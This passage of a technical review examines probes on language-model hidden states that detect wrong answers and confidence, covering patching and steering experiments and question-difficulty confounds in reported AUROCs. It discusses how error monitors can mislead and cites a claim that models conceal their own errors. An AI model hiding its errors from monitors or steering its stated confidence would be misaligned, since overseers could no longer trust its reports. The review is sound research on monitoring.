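If blocking attention to the question lowered a linear probe's w·h + b, the value before the sigmoid, by 4 for every answer, then all answers would depend on the question equally. An answer that started at 0.95 would drop to 0.26, changing the probe's verdict from right to wrong, while one that started at 0.05 would drop to 0.001 and still be judged wrong. Under the definition, the first would be question-anchored and the second answer-anchored. The changes in probability, 0.69 and 0.05, would seem to support this distinction.

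In this imaginary case, the question-anchored group would be the answers the probe had rated as right. Most of them would be right, since the probe is fairly accurate, and most would concern well-known subjects. The link between the routes and the model's knowledge could therefore follow partly from how the routes are defined. So could the classifier's ability to predict the route, because a state that reveals the probe's first rating would also reveal the route.

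Luo and colleagues first measured, without using a threshold, how strongly attention from the question affects the probe's loss (its training error). They found one cluster of answers near zero and another much higher. But their measure multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss, which here contains the factor p − z, where p is the probe's score and z is the true label. When the probe is confident and right, p − z is close to zero regardless of what the score depends on, so the cluster near zero could contain many answers that were just easy to judge.

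Some of the evidence is harder to explain this way. The patching test used only correct answers, most of which the probe had presumably rated as correct, so the starting verdicts should have differed much less. The two groups still reacted differently, although an answer that started far above the threshold would resist both the blocking and the patching. The detector results also show that the division into groups is useful for detection, whatever its cause. When Luo and colleagues assigned answers to the two specialised probes at random, the result was clearly worse than a single ordinary probe, and blending two ordinary probes brought little or no gain.

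Some verdicts seem to depend on the question much more than others do. It is less certain that there are two distinct mechanisms, or that one of them handles well-known facts. A good test would be to compare the two groups' accuracy among answers with the same starting score.

If the signal does depend on recall for well-known subjects, popular misconceptions will be a problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors with no basis in what the model has learned from errors based on a strong but misleading association. The second kind produces hidden states much like those of correct recall, and the paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. Orgad and colleagues found something similar on TriviaQA. Probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions to which a model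 gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. These probes are therefore weakest on the errors that a model repeats with confidence, for which a monitor would be most valuable.

### The peak in other models

The signal at the answer tokens persists in a larger model. In Luo and colleagues' tests, an ordinary probe at the last answer token of Llama 3 70B scored between 0.74 and 0.87 on the four datasets, about the same as in the 8-billion-parameter version. We can't tell from these scores whether the answer tokens are still better than other positions in the larger model.

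Two studies find no peak at the answer, but neither aligns replies by where the answer appears. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed the state before the first word and at the next four positions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was highest before the first word, at 0.63, and fell to 0.60 by the last position. They counted positions from the start of the reply, so the answer could fall at any of these positions or after them. With only 500 trivia questions, their probes were also weak. The best one for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.67, while the model's average token probability reached 0.75. Adding the probe's direction to the state before the first word corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models.

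*DRIFT* (2026) used longer answers, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned through exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The researchers trained a detector on complete answers and tested it on partial ones. Its AUROC rose steadily, by 0.049 in total, as the share of the answer it was given increased from 5% to 100%. Some of this gain may come from training the detector only on complete answers, which puts it at a disadvantage on partial ones. Either way, most of what it could detect was already available near the start of the answer.

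Liu and colleagues provide the best check on newer models. In Qwen3.5-9B, their version of Azaria and Mitchell's older classifier beat their version of Orgad and colleagues' probe on seven of eight tests and tied with it on the other. This shows that reading the exact answer isn't enough to make a probe the best available, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the classifiers also differ in other ways.

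Liu and colleagues' own detector combines hidden states, token probabilities and attention patterns from the question, the answer and any retrieved passages. To find out which of these texts mattered, they removed each in turn and retrained the detector. Removing the answer tokens lowered AUROC the most, but only by about 0.01 when the model answered from memory and 0.02 when it had a passage to read. Removing the question or the passage lowered it by at most 0.006. These small losses suggest that most of the information is available in more than one place and that the answer tokens add a little that the detector can't get elsewhere, whereas Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector draws almost entirely on the answer.

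Removing the answer tokens may not have removed every trace of the answer, because the attention measurements for the question include attention from the answer tokens. A simpler explanation is that the model always took the most probable next token, so each question had only one answer and a detector could do well just by learning which questions the model gets wrong.

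## What is stored at the end of a sentence and just after an answer?

After a model writes "Hartford", it computes a state at the full stop and another at the newline. If it later has to judge the statement or rate its confidence, it can get information about the answer only from states at earlier positions. Experiments that change those states suggest that the ones at punctuation hold a good part of this information, even though probes on the last token of a reply usually rank answers less well than probes on the answer itself.

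### The full stop after a statement

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama 2 models two labelled statements followed by an unlabelled one: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every hidden state. Then they reran the false version many times, each time putting in one state from the true version, and measured

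log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

A higher value means that the new state pushes the verdict toward "TRUE".

In Llama 2 13B, states in three places had a clear effect: the city's name, where the prompts differ; the last word of the statement and the full stop after it; and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write its verdict. "Canada" and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so their states can differ only because attention has moved information there from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these states represent whether the whole statement is true. They preferred to read the full stop because states at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true.

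Patching doesn't prove that these states represent truth, since attention might simply have copied "Toronto" there. Steering gives better evidence. Marks and Tegmark took the average state for true statements about cities minus the average for false ones, using both plain and negated statements. They added this direction at the same positions in prompts about the meaning of Spanish words, and scored the effect on false statements as

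(D(steered) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

Here D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). A score of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The score was 0.85 in Llama 2 13B and 0.81 in Llama 2 70B. Because the effect was on Spanish vocabulary, a copied city name can't explain it.

The direction might still represent how likely the text is, because true statements about Spanish words are also much more likely text (the correlation is 0.95). A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false labels, scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Negated statements separate truth from likelihood better, since the true ones are usually the less likely text. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes better at classifying negated statements about Spanish words,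 whereas probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood conflict. So the states contain information beyond likelihood, although the steering test alone can't show this.

A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much steering along its direction affected the model. A logistic regression probe trained on the same city statements classified the Spanish ones about as well as the difference of averages did, but steering the 13-billion-parameter model along the logistic regression direction scored only 0.33.

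The largest model, Llama 2 70B, was also less consistent about where it stored the information. When Marks and Tegmark patched it, the end of the sentence mattered for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. Steering at that position still changed the model's verdicts on Spanish words, so a model can respond to steering at a position where it may not normally store the information. These results all come from one family of models. The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so the models may have stored whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true.

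### Reading the word that settles the matter

Most truth probes read the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this assumes the signal reaches that token intact. They would instead read the point where the statement becomes true or false. For example, "The city of Riga is in" can begin a true or a false statement, and adding "Latvia" makes it true.

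Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, uses every token in a statement. Training selects the tokens that best separate the classes, but only from the deciding part of the statement. The probe also has a third class, "neither", for statements the model can't have learned anything about. To create examples, they invented names for places, drugs and words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

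In tests on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary true-or-false probes trained on the last token did moderately well on that token. They did much worse when they scored every token and the highest score decided the class. They gave high-confidence truth scores to words like "the" and "city" before the sentence had claimed anything. The sAwMIL probe did about equally well in both settings and transferred better to new topics.

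A three-class probe trained only on last tokens did about as well on them as sAwMIL, so the signal does reach the end of these short statements. The ordinary probes' trouble seems to come largely from having no "neither" class. Their poor results on other tokens are unsurprising, since their training included no states from the middle of a sentence. In nearly every statement the deciding word or phrase comes right at the end, so the data can't show how well the signal survives a long clause after it. The tests do show that a probe trained at the end of a sentence may give confident but meaningless results elsewhere, which matters for any monitor that scores each token as the model writes it.

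Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered their models, and the difference of averages had the weakest effect of the four directions they compared. Marks and Tegmark had found it stronger than the alternatives in seven of eight comparisons. The two tests differ, however, and a direction that works well in one may not work well in the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered just before the deciding word and measured whether the correct word became more likely, while Marks and Tegmark steered after the statement was complete and measured the model's verdict on it.

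### Computed on request or stored in advance?

In these experiments, someone else wrote the statement. Kumaran and colleagues study how Gemma 3 27B rates its own answers, and in particular when it computes its confidence. They compare two hypotheses. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer only when someone asks for a rating. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result at a nearby token, and retrieves it when someone asks for a rating.

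The causal mask makes the difference testable, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The prompt contains the question, Gemma's earlier answer, a newline, more than a hundred tokens of instructions about the rating, and finally "Confidence:". If the newline holds a confidence level that the model uses, the model must have computed it before the request.

One weakness in this design is that the prompt begins by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave before. This opening doesn't mention a rating, but ordinary conversations don't have one like it, and the state at the newline could reflect an expectation that something about the answer will follow. In a sequel, some of the same researchers show the model only the question and "Your answer:" before the newline and also find a usable evaluation there, so the opening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

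The main experiments use trivia questions, and Gemma answered 77% of them correctly. Most answers were a few tokens long, and the prompt told the model not to reason before giving its rating.

### Changing the state at the newline

Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted one group's average state from the other's to get a steering direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the direction to 3% of the length of the state at each layer, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at one position and one layer. Half of the 200 test questions were high-confidence and half were low-confidence, with an average rating of 0.55.

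Adding the direction at the newline raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering also worked at the last answer token, but not at the first answer token, at the token after the newline, or at an earlier colon within the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues concentrate on the newline because the last answer token mixes the answer itself with any judgment of it.

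For patching, they measured how much of the original rating came back when they restored a single state after overwriting the answer:

recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the newline's state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the drop in the rating, and restoring the next token's recovered nothing (−1%). A 24% recovery would raise a rating that had been corrupted from 0.95 to 0.05 back to about 0.27. Restoring the final colon's state recovered nearly everything, but only after layer 30, which is unsurprising because the model writes its rating from that state. The newline's effect peaks earlier in the network, which is more informative.

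Replacing the newline's state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. The same replacement one token later had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues also swapped the newline's state between questions to test whether it held only the answer's content. Inserting any state from another question could disturb the model, so they compared swaps between cases with different confidence to control swaps between cases with similar confidence, and matched the cases by length. A state from a low-confidence case lowered a high rating, and a state from a high-confidence case raised a low one, by more than the control swaps did. The effect peaked at layer 26. The newline therefore holds a level of confidence that still affects the rating when moved to a different question and answer. The swaps don't show whether that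 level reflects the answer or just how easy the question was.

Interventions can also mislead by pushing a model into states it never normally reaches. Kumaran and colleagues report that theirs stayed within natural variation, but this isn't quite true of the stronger steering. At the newline, 95% of pairs of ordinary states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Steering at strength 2 stayed in that range, while strength 5 gave 0.992 to 0.994. But changes of about the same size at the next token had no effect on the ratings, so general damage is a poor explanation for the effect at the newline.

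### The route from the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in the ten-class prompt and in a much shorter one, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has only a few tokens between the newline and the final colon. The table shows how often this changed the first token of the rating.

| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | Short | About 10% |
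| From the final colon to the token after the newline (control) | Short | About 10% |
| From the final colon to the newline | Short | About 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| From the newline to the answer | Short | About 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| From all later tokens to the newline | Ten-class | 20% |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | Ten-class | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | Ten-class | 20% |
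| From all later tokens to the whole answer | Ten-class | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | Ten-class | 40% |

In the short prompt, the order of the layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the rating. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than the control. In the long prompt, letting only the newline read the last answer token reduced the changes from 50% to 20%, so the newline can pass on much of the information the model needs.

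The information also takes other paths. When no later token could read the newline in the long prompt, 80% of the ratings stayed the same. Blocking only the final colon from reading the newline had no effect in that prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels through the instructions in between.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their experiments rule out computation on request. The evidence counts against the simplest version, in which the model computes a rating from scratch at the final colon. But the instruction tokens also come after the request begins and can attend to the answer, so some of the computation could happen there. The short prompt leaves little room for this, but with that prompt the newline's effect was only 11 percentage points above the control. Kumaran and colleagues also call cached retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one,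 which seems a fairer reading than their stronger claim.

### More than token probability

The stored confidence does not appear to be just a copy of the token probabilities. The model computes the probability of the answer's first token from the state at the colon just before the answer, but steering, patching and ablation at that colon had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

This null result has a narrow scope. For an answer like "New Haven", the model predicts only the first token at the colon, and the probability of "Haven" comes from the state at "New". A model could also hold the same information in more than one place.

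Regression gives more direct evidence. The six summaries of token probability explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. When Kumaran and colleagues added the newline's state at layer 40, the explained share rose by 38 percentage points, to about 48%. The 38% is therefore what the state explains beyond token probability, although they present it in the main text as what the state explains by itself.

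A separate regression on the newline's state alone explained about 75%, compared with about 20% for the state at the colon before the answer. The paper doesn't explain the gap between this 75% and the 38%. It probably comes from the penalty that each regression puts on large weights, which Kumaran and colleagues tuned for the 75% figure but fixed at a low value for the 38% one. Each state has 5,376 numbers and there were only 3,000 questions, so a regression with a weak penalty will fit a lot of noise. If the 75% is right and applies to the same questions, the state adds at least 65 percentage points to what token probability explains. With either figure, token probability accounts for only a small part of the stored signal.

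The ratings also depend on the prompt. Gemma had already rated each answer when it originally answered the questions, but the instructions about confidence came first in that prompt. Those ratings have a correlation of 0.63 with the later ones for the same answers, so one set explains about 40% of the variation in the other. The 10% explained by token probabilities can be compared with that figure.

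A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate. In this experiment, average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the stated ratings did. Results from other comparisons of the two conflict, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one does better can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers stay the same.

### Other tasks, and a model that reasons

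Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main interventions with ratings from 0 to 100, maths problems, multiple-choice questions and Qwen 2.5 7B. The newline mattered each time, and the token after it didn't. Steering was weaker in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, the swaps mainly raised low ratings and did little to lower high ones, which may be because Gemma rated most of its multiple-choice answers highly.

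Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, is a harder test because it reasons at length before it answers. It wrote up to 1,024 tokens before rating its answer. The researchers overwrote the question, the reasoning and the answer, then restored only the newline after the response. This recovered a substantial part of the rating, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. Swapping newline states also moved the ratings, again mostly upward. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so there were few low ratings to work with.

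Ablating the newline had no effect on Magistral, though it did affect Gemma. Probes suggest this is because Magistral stores the signal at many positions, so removing one copy makes little difference. The rating became easier to read as the reasoning went on, and by the last token of the reasoning it was about as readable as at the newline. In a reasoning model, then, the newline holds enough of the signal to influence the rating, but the model doesn't depend on it.

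### Spotting an error and fixing it

In the sequel, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) test whether the same state also predicts how a model checks its own work. They first had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". Finally, they asked for the correct answer, which gave the model a chance to revise its first one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

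They trained probes on the newline between the answer and the instruction to check it. The baseline combined the model's observable signals, including token probability and stated confidence. For predicting the verdict on all answers, the baseline also included whether the answer was correct, which is information a live monitor would not have. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| What the probe predicts | Cases | Best baseline | Newline probe |
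|---|---|---|---|
| The model's "Y" or "N", all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model's "Y" or "N", wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is now right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

A plot of the probe's scores on wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.892 instead of 0.958. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are far above the baseline.

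The first two rows show how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong. Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers but flagged 540 of its 1,764 wrong ones, so a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would catch only 31% of the errors. Used as a yes-or-no score for correctness, the verdict has an AUROC of about 0.64, the average of 98% and 31%. Gemma's stated confidence did better, at 0.74. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but only 0.46 with the answer's correctness.

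Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer afterwards, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. They argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors, because the answer it chose is by definition the one it rates most likely.

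That argument goes too far, because a first-order system could flag its own answer as probably wrong. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it will choose the first, which by the same probabilities is more likely wrong than right. The data are better evidence. Among wrong answers, token probability predicted Gemma's verdict barely better than guessing (0.53), while Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.70. The verdict on these answers therefore doesn't depend mainly on token probability.

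The probe was much weaker at predicting whether a correction would succeed. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the baseline did no better than guessing. A score that low would be of little use for deciding when to ask for a second attempt. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a similar result, with 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the baseline.

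Two other tests gave higher scores. In one, GPT-4o supplied wrong answers for Gemma to check, and the probe predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly itself, so the probe may mainly have separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The other test asked whether one sentence follows from another, with only three possible labels, and the AUROC was 0.862. A probe trained on corrections in one task scored close to chance on the other, so the probes don't seem to detect a general signal that an error is fixable.

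To test whether the probe only measured Gemma's knowledge of each subject, the researchers trained another probe to predict P(IK), which they estimated from 20 sampled answers per question. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.007). This is weak evidence that the probes are independent, because random directions would also be nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores if the activations they take as input vary together.

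### Sufficient, but not necessary

The sequel also changed the states. It measured the effect with d′, which compares how often the model confirms right answers and wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. d′ is about 1 for a model that confirms 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and 0 for a model that confirms both at the same rate.

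On 1,000 questions, overwriting the answer reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of the loss, restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74%, and restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35 recovered all of it. From earlier to later layers, the order is again answer, newline, output.

Ablating the newline alone had almost no effect at any layer. Ablating the last answer token reduced d′ to below zero at layer 22 but no longer mattered by layer 30. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both positions ablated. So the newline contributes, but its effect is visible only when the model can't get the information from the answer token. The pattern was the same in Qwen.

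In the first study, by contrast, ablating the newline somewhat disrupted Gemma's ratings. Judging an answer "Y" or "N" may depend less on the newline than choosing among ten confidence levels does.

### Readable in many places, used in few

A probe can read Gemma's confidence at many positions after the answer. In the first study, these included tokens within the instructions and the token after the newline. In the sequel, a probe could read the model's upcoming verdict 6, 12 and 18 tokens after the newline. But changing the token after the newline had no effect on the rating or the verdict. The sequel also found no effect from a change nine tokens later.

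Backup copies could explain why ablating these positions has no effect, since the model could use the same information from elsewhere. They explain the patching results less easily, because the researchers had overwritten the answer, which also corrupted the other copies, and restoring the state after the newline still recovered nothing. A linear probe could decode the information there, but the model didn't use it from that position, at least not when the researchers restored one layer at a time.

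A monitor that only reads states can get a useful score from the token after the newline even if the model's later computation doesn't use that state. But a developer who wants to correct a model's stated confidence can't pick a position by probe accuracy alone.

Both studies also used a format in which a newline always followed the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", a comma follows the answer, and the newline comes only after the rest of the sentence. Neither study tested whether the comma would play the same role as the newline did, or whether the newline would still play it.

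## When does the signal say more than how hard the question is?

Suppose researchers collect one reply to each of a thousand questions and find that a probe separates right replies from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The probe may be detecting that particular replies went wrong, or it may be detecting which questions the model tends to fail, in which case it would give any reply to those questions a low score. With one reply per question, the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Most experiments in the previous sections had this design.

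A probe that measures only the question's difficulty doesn't need the answer, so a monitor could just as well read the last prompt token.

### How difficulty enters the AUROC

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut gives a formula that separates the two explanations. Of the right-wrong pairs that an AUROC compares, let λ be the share in which both attempts are at the same question. Then

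pooled AUROC = λ·within + (1 − λ)·between

where "within" is the AUROC over same-question pairs and "between" is the AUROC over all other pairs. For a score that depends only on the question, every same-question pair is a tie, which counts as half a win. That is why "within" is exactly 0.5, however well the score ranks the questions.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10. The ten right attempts and ten wrong ones form 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. The score is 0.9 for every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one.

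| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Wins for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The score wins 90 of 100 pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. In the formula, λ is 0.18, "within" is 0.5 and "between" is 81/82:

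0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90

The pooled AUROC also rises little when a probe gets better at detecting errors in individual attempts. If a better probe ranked 70% of same-question pairs correctly but did no better on pairs from different questions, its pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.936. With one attempt per question, there are no same-question pairs and λ is zero.

Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is right. He scored each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was either 0 or 1. It still reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using any text from the problem or the reasoning. On 64 graduate-level science questions, each with 256 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, it reached 0.917.

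Bulut gives an AUROC range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes on reasoning traces. The comparison is loose because difficulty predicts correctness better in some question sets than in others, and the probe studies used different sets. But it means a pooled AUROC in this range is not, by itself, evidence that a probe detects anything about the attempt.

The signal at the answer tokens has been tested more strictly, with question difficulty held constant. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 replies to the same question, and it picked out rare correct answers far more often than random selection did. There is less evidence of this kind for reasoning traces.

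### The first tokens of reasoning

A long chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens before the answer, so an early warning would be especially useful. In 2025, Joey David reported that a probe on the first four tokens of a trace predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, using one trace per problem. Bulut reconstructed the study using public data with 256 traces for each of 128 maths problems, all generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

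Bulut ran the traces through a compressed copy of the model to recover the hidden states, and trained probes on the last four tokens at ten points in each trace. The pooled test used eight traces per problem. The within-question test used all the traces for the 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong attempts. These problems accounted for 94% of the failures.

A probe trained across problems may learn mostly difficulty and miss a weaker signal about each attempt. Bulut therefore trained a second probe after subtracting each problem's average state, which removes whatever all attempts at a problem share. The table gives AUROCs for both probes.

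| Tokens written | Ordinary probe, pooled | Ordinary probe, within question | Second probe, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

At four tokens the pooled result matches David's, but the same probe does no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. The 95% interval for its within-question score runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so any average effect is likely small. The pooled score then falls quickly, and the states of later tokens reflect the problem's difficulty much less than those of the first few. An early probe of this kind mostly picks up information that was already in the prompt.

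In three of the 22 problems, however, a probe trained on that problem alone had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 at token four. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning. Bulut's average weights each problem by its number of failures, and these three account for only 84 of the 2,178, so they barely affect it. But if a model is usually right, failures will be rare on most of the problems where it is monitored, so these three may be more relevant than their small weight in the average implies.

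Bulut also ran a pre-registered test on two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83 using the problem's difficulty grade, its topic, a few text statistics and which model was answering. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85.

This null result is weak evidence. The gain of 0.026 has a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167, so a useful signal remains possible. The test covered only 33 attempts, and the baseline was already perfect for Gemma. The fifteen measurements included how uncertain the model's predictions were and how far its hidden state moved from token to token, but not the hidden states themselves, which contain most of what a probe would use.

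Even a perfect probe couldn't fully predict the outcome at this stage, because part of it is not yet determined. Bulut cut traces off at various points and had the model continue from each point several times. At 148 points, one, two or three of the first four continuations succeeded. After eight continuations, 55 of those points still had three to five successes. As with the thirty replies to the Connecticut question, no probe reading the states up to the cut can predict which continuation will succeed.

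### Answers that come too soon

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer early signal on a different task. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. In each puzzle, the model gets facts and if-then rules and must judge a further claim as true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the average hidden state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin excluded replies that stated an answer within those 48 tokens.

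On the first set of questions, the probe scored 0.758 and token probabilities scored 0.515. But token probabilities contain little information about difficulty. For a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin built a stronger baseline by adding facts about each question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps in the proof. These facts included the correct option, which a real monitor wouldn't know. This baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The interval for the 0.053 gain over the baseline just includes zero.

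Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Both answers share the prompt, so only the 48 tokens of reasoning can make the scores differ. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), so some of the signal reflects the particular attempt rather than the difficulty of the question.

In checks made afterwards, Kirin found that the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one in 78% of all 237 pairs in this set. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. So the probe seems to pick up early signs that the model will answer too soon, much like the short failed attempts in Bulut's data. Waiting for both answers and trusting the slower one would have been right in 78% of the pairs, compared with 71% for the probe, but the probe gives its score earlier.

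The result doesn't yet extend to other settings. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on the school maths problems of GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic task with a closely related Ouro model. Both intervals include the chance level of 50%. On GSM8K, right and wrong answers came at about the same time, so a probe that detects haste would do little to tell them apart.

### Intermediate answers

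A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and tries another approach, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the traces of six open reasoning models into chunks, each with one intermediate answer. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the answers and trained a probe on the last token of each chunk. Most of the probes scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on. One passed 0.9 on AIME competition problems, but that test used only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

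For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's accuracy on the MATH problems rose as the model got closer to the answer. It was about 14% below its peak a tenth of the way through a chunk and 10% below it halfway through, and it peaked at 79%. This rise is more informative than the level of accuracy, because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best.

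Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer scored high enough. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed (88.2%, against 88.6% without early stopping). The probe also did better than stopping after a fixed number of answers. But a score based on difficulty alone could do that too, by stopping at the first answer to easy problems and letting the model continue with hard ones.

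Zhang and colleagues used neither a question-only baseline nor a within-question comparison, although many of their traces contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Bulut predicts that these controls would substantially lower the reported scores. Comparing answers within one trace would also require controlling for the order of the answers. If models correct wrong answers more often than they abandon right ones, later answers will be right more often, and a probe could succeed by detecting how far along the trace is.

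### The end of the trace

Several 2026 studies find a stronger signal late in the reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to number its reasoning steps on GSM8K problems. Classifiers on the hidden states around the first steps scored about 0.63, averaged over layers. Classifiers on the states around the last step and just before the answer scored 0.83, with a peak of 0.87.

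The model gave one deterministic answer per question, so this study can't compare attempts at the same question. The rise along the trace could still reflect difficulty, because the model's work can make difficulty easier to read even though the question itself doesn't get harder. Sun and colleagues found that the current step number can be read from the hidden state with high accuracy, so the last step's state may reveal how long the solution was. In Kirin's GSM8K data, length features alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. The same caution applies to Magistral Small, whose confidence rating became easier to read as its reasoning went on.

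Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared attempts at the same problem in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their probe on the last token of a finished trace scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B on 200 maths problems. They then sampled five traces for each of 50 problems. For problems that had both right and wrong traces, they compared the probe's scores for the two groups.

In four ordinary models, the difference was 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, based on 13 to 24 problems per model. If the scores are roughly normal and this is the usual Cohen's d, that corresponds to a within-question AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. For Qwen2.5-3B it would be about 0.65, far below 0.95. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

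Yuan and colleagues also ran another within-question test, in which the probe chose among 12 traces for the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it did no better than random choice.

They report an AUROC of 0.79 for the first step of reasoning, against 0.59 for a classifier based on the words of that step. They conclude that the model conceals its errors. But the comparison includes no question-only baseline, and they applied the within-question control only to finished traces. The first-step result could therefore mostly reflect how hard the question is, as David's result turned out to.

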